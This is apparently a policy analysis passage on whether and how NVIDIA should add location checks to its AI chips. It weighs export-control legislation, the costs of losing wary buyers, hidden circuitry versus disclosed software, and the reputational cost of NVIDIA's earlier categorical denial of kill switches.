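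Engineering cost hardly matters. CSIS estimates that a firmware update for location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The table's $20 million is slightly more than the two combined, and even ten times that amount would not change either result. CSIS also calls the engineering burden "significant", which seems inconsistent with its own figures unless a company redesigns the chip. Designing a leading AI chip costs over $500 million, though most of that is unrelated to location. CSIS thinks chipmakers worry less about the technical cost than about how foreign markets would react.

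The fall in the chance of a ban is the hardest number to estimate. For sales to China, the fall may be close to zero, because Washington objects to certain Chinese users having the chips at all. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". According to Hendrix's transcript, he also complained about Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which a location check would not detect. NVIDIA had announced its requirement three days earlier, but on the day of the hearing Scott still agreed to add a bill banning some chip sales to the defence package. Perhaps NVIDIA acted too late to get credit. A check should reduce the chance of a ban more for sales to Southeast Asia, where fear of smuggling is one of the reasons for the restrictions.

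How much a chipmaker loses when a customer leaves depends on supply. A company that cannot meet demand can sell that customer's chips to another buyer, so only sales it cannot replace should count as losses. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that NVIDIA makes neoclouds name their customers before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Neoclouds that accept those terms are unlikely to stop buying because of free monitoring software. They may be less willing to accept such conditions when chips are easier to get.

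The model also leaves out competitors. A ban would hit every American chipmaker, so a company that makes a ban less likely by adding the features also helps its rivals, but only that company would lose wary buyers. If NVIDIA makes 90% of the $10 billion in threatened sales, a 10-point fall in the chance of a ban is worth $0.9 billion to it, compared with $0.05 billion for a rival that makes 5%. A smaller company like AMD therefore has more reason than NVIDIA to wait, since it could let NVIDIA add the features first and then court the customers NVIDIA upsets.

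### Five degrees of preparation

Companies can also prepare for a law without shipping a finished feature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that it takes time to develop on-chip features that don't cost too much or make the chip slower or less secure. CSIS says major design changes usually take two to three years, but the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require checks within one year. Barnett similarly argues that governments can preserve the option of restraining AI later while giving up relatively little today. But preparation can be wasted if no law passes, and the White House and the technology industry still opposed the bill in August 2026, according to Chalfant.

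The table compares five ways for a company to prepare, assuming that it tells the truth.

| Preparation | What a buyer could suspect | What the company could truthfully deny | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The company has already put the results into its chips | That any product contains the feature | Easily; the company can end the project |
| Published prototype | The feature would work on chips the buyer already owns | That it has shipped the feature, but not that the feature is feasible | Partly; the company can drop it, but others know it works |
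| Unused circuitry in shipped chips | The circuitry is active, or an update could activate it | Only that the circuitry is active | Not in chips already sold |
| Opt-in software | The software collects more than the company admits, or will become compulsory | That owners who do not install it are being tracked by it | Easily; the owner can remove it |
| Contractual requirement | The US government will get the data, and refusing will cost the buyer future supplies | Hidden access and remote shutdown, but not tracking or pressure to accept it | Fairly easily; the company can drop the term, but not erase the precedent |

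Even research can attract suspicion, since the CAC relied on unnamed experts who thought the technology was mature. A published prototype also makes it harder for a company to call a feature infeasible. Once developers had demonstrated location checks on NVIDIA's H100s, as Dorsey notes, NVIDIA could deny only that it had shipped them. But publication can also reassure buyers, because outsiders who can see how a check works in software have less reason to imagine secret hardware. According to a news story carried by LexisNexis, software experts said that NVIDIA could build location checks without compromising the security of its products.

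NVIDIA moved from opt-in software to a contractual requirement in 2026. The requirement imposes more on customers, but a neocloud knows what it has to install, can read the agent's code and can work out what the data would reveal. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a city but not a building.

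### Why hidden circuitry is the hardest to defend

Undisclosed circuitry burdens customers less than a contractual requirement because it does nothing until someone activates it. But it would be the worst option if anyone found it.

Suppose a company adds a circuit that could stop a chip from working unless it has a location permit. The company leaves the circuit switched off and undocumented, hoping to save two years if Congress passes a law requiring it. A researcher then finds it. The company says, truthfully, that it has never used the circuit and was only preparing for possible legislation. But this confirms buyers' fear that the company secretly built something into their chips for the US government. If the company's signed firmware can switch the circuit on, a single update could give the chip a working kill switch.

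The company would struggle to prove even the true part of its denial. Signed reports from its own chip would not help much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer could put a backdoor in the attestation system itself, and that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce valid attestations for a fake system. An audit could not rule out a secret order or a later update. Scher and Thiergart would also doubt other companies in the supply chain, such as the chip's manufacturer and its memory supplier.

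Parts of a chip that outsiders can't inspect already raise suspicions of tracking, even when they have ordinary purposes. In an article quoted by Asia Times, the Chinese technology columnist Wang Xinxi wrote that NVIDIA "may have already added location-tracking functions", although Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act. He pointed to private areas in the chips where data is encrypted. This is weak evidence of tracking, because chips also need encrypted storage to protect keys and customers' data. An undocumented location circuit would have been much stronger evidence, and its discovery would have made NVIDIA's other denials harder to believe.

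A company could avoid much of the problem by documenting the circuit, letting researchers examine it and telling customers what would activate it. Some customers would refuse to buy the chip, but nobody would discover a hidden circuit after the sale.

Chipmakers also have little reason to hide a circuit for location checks, because the checks can run in software and the June 2026 bill does not direct Commerce to require physical changes. Special circuitry would be more useful for stronger controls, such as the licence check that Foster wants. Wary buyers fear these controls most, so hiding them would do the most damage.

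### Would a mandate make the features cheaper?

A law that required location checks from every American chipmaker would remove one risk of adding them first, because customers who disliked the checks could no longer avoid them by switching from NVIDIA to AMD. A chipmaker could also say that it had no choice, which is easier to explain abroad than volunteering.

But a mandate would also confirm that the feature serves a government. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international arm, accepted that "prudent export control" could coexist with respect for rights, but warned that tracking in every advanced chip would erode trust. CSIS expects Beijing to portray even limited requirements as American overreach and to use them to persuade non-aligned countries to choose other suppliers. If customers object, a company can drop a feature it added voluntarily, but it has to keep a mandated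 one until the government changes the rules.

Which effect is larger depends on where unhappy customers could go. In the earlier open-market example, a company that acted alone put $10 billion of purchases at risk and raised the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points, for an expected loss of $3 billion. Suppose other American companies could have supplied $6 billion of those purchases. A mandate would cover those companies too, leaving $4 billion at risk. Even if the official purpose of the checks made customers more suspicious and raised the chance of losing the purchases by 50 points instead of 30, the expected loss would fall to $2 billion. But if American rivals could have supplied only $1 billion, $9 billion would still be at risk, and the same 50-point increase would raise the expected loss to $4.5 billion.

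China resembles the second situation, because customers who leave NVIDIA there are likely to turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier, which an American law would not bind. In most other countries, NVIDIA's main competitors are also American, so a mandate would probably reduce the sales NVIDIA loses by adding the features. The mandate might not treat all American companies alike, though, since the June 2026 text lets Commerce set different requirements for different firms.

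NVIDIA's own requirement has also weakened the objection that a mandate would reveal a government purpose. NVIDIA has already told buyers that Fleet Intelligence is connected to BIS audits, so those who worry about Washington's involvement would learn little more about the software's purpose from a mandate. A mandate would, however, make it harder for NVIDIA to drop the requirement.

CSIS warns that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could attract customers because their products seem less politically encumbered. It compares the H20 with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently reconsidered or decided against buying, partly because they worried that the United States could control the jet through its software. The comparison supports the idea that allies care about foreign control, though cost and a wish for strategic autonomy also influenced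 them. It is weaker evidence of how easily they could replace NVIDIA. A country that rejects the F-35 can buy another modern fighter, but CSIS names no European or Israeli company that can supply AI chips on NVIDIA's scale. These rivals are therefore mostly a long-term threat, and one that depends on governments paying to develop an alternative.

CSIS would prefer voluntary verification, with easier access to American technology for companies that take part. This would help a chipmaker more than a vague hope of avoiding a ban, because the chipmaker could tell customers what they would get in return for taking part. Wary customers could decline, but so could smugglers, so officials would still need another way to find them.

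### The cost of a categorical denial

NVIDIA's public denial in August 2025 made it harder for the company to explain adding such features later. David Reber wrote that its chips "do not and should not" have kill switches and backdoors. A company can update a statement about what its chips contain when the chips change, but it will have much more trouble explaining a change in what it says they should contain. This applies even when, as with Fleet Intelligence, the new feature arguably falls outside the original promise.

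Readers are also likely to remember such a promise as broader than it was. CGTN reported that Reber had denied kill switches, backdoors and "other remote-control features", especially in the H20, but his post never mentioned the H20. Supporters of location checks have made his words sound more favorable to such checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but Reber had written "optional software features". Without "optional", the sentence fits a compulsory check much better. NVIDIA now has to explain its requirement to people who think it promised never to track chips and to others who think it approved of location software all along.

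NVIDIA's reluctance to say publicly what it could build caused a similar problem in Washington. Foster described private assurances that the company could implement the bill's measures. *MIT Technology Review* observed that these went further than anything NVIDIA had said publicly, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). NVIDIA could reasonably have opposed a mandate while admitting that it was feasible. Leaving the public argument about feasibility to its trade association made NVIDIA's other objections easier to dismiss.

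Huang's statements about smuggling carried a similar risk. The CAIS Action Fund quotes him as claiming there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, but in December 2026 he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had accused him in her opening statement of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China.

NVIDIA could have issued a narrower denial in August 2025. If it was true, the company could have said that no H20 it had sold reported its location to NVIDIA or to any government, and that only the owner could shut one down. It could also have promised to announce any change before shipping it. This would have answered the CAC's question about tracking more directly than Reber's post did, and would have let NVIDIA introduce Fleet Intelligence later without appearing to reverse itself.

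The drawback of promising to announce changes is that it reminds buyers that changes are possible. A Chinese company choosing between the H20 and a Huawei chip might have found a promise never to make changes more reassuring than a promise to disclose them. NVIDIA was trying to restart H20 sales that month, and a categorical denial may have looked like the safer choice. The denial did not bring the sales back, and sixteen months later NVIDIA had to explain to foreign neoclouds why software it had called optional was now a condition of doing business.
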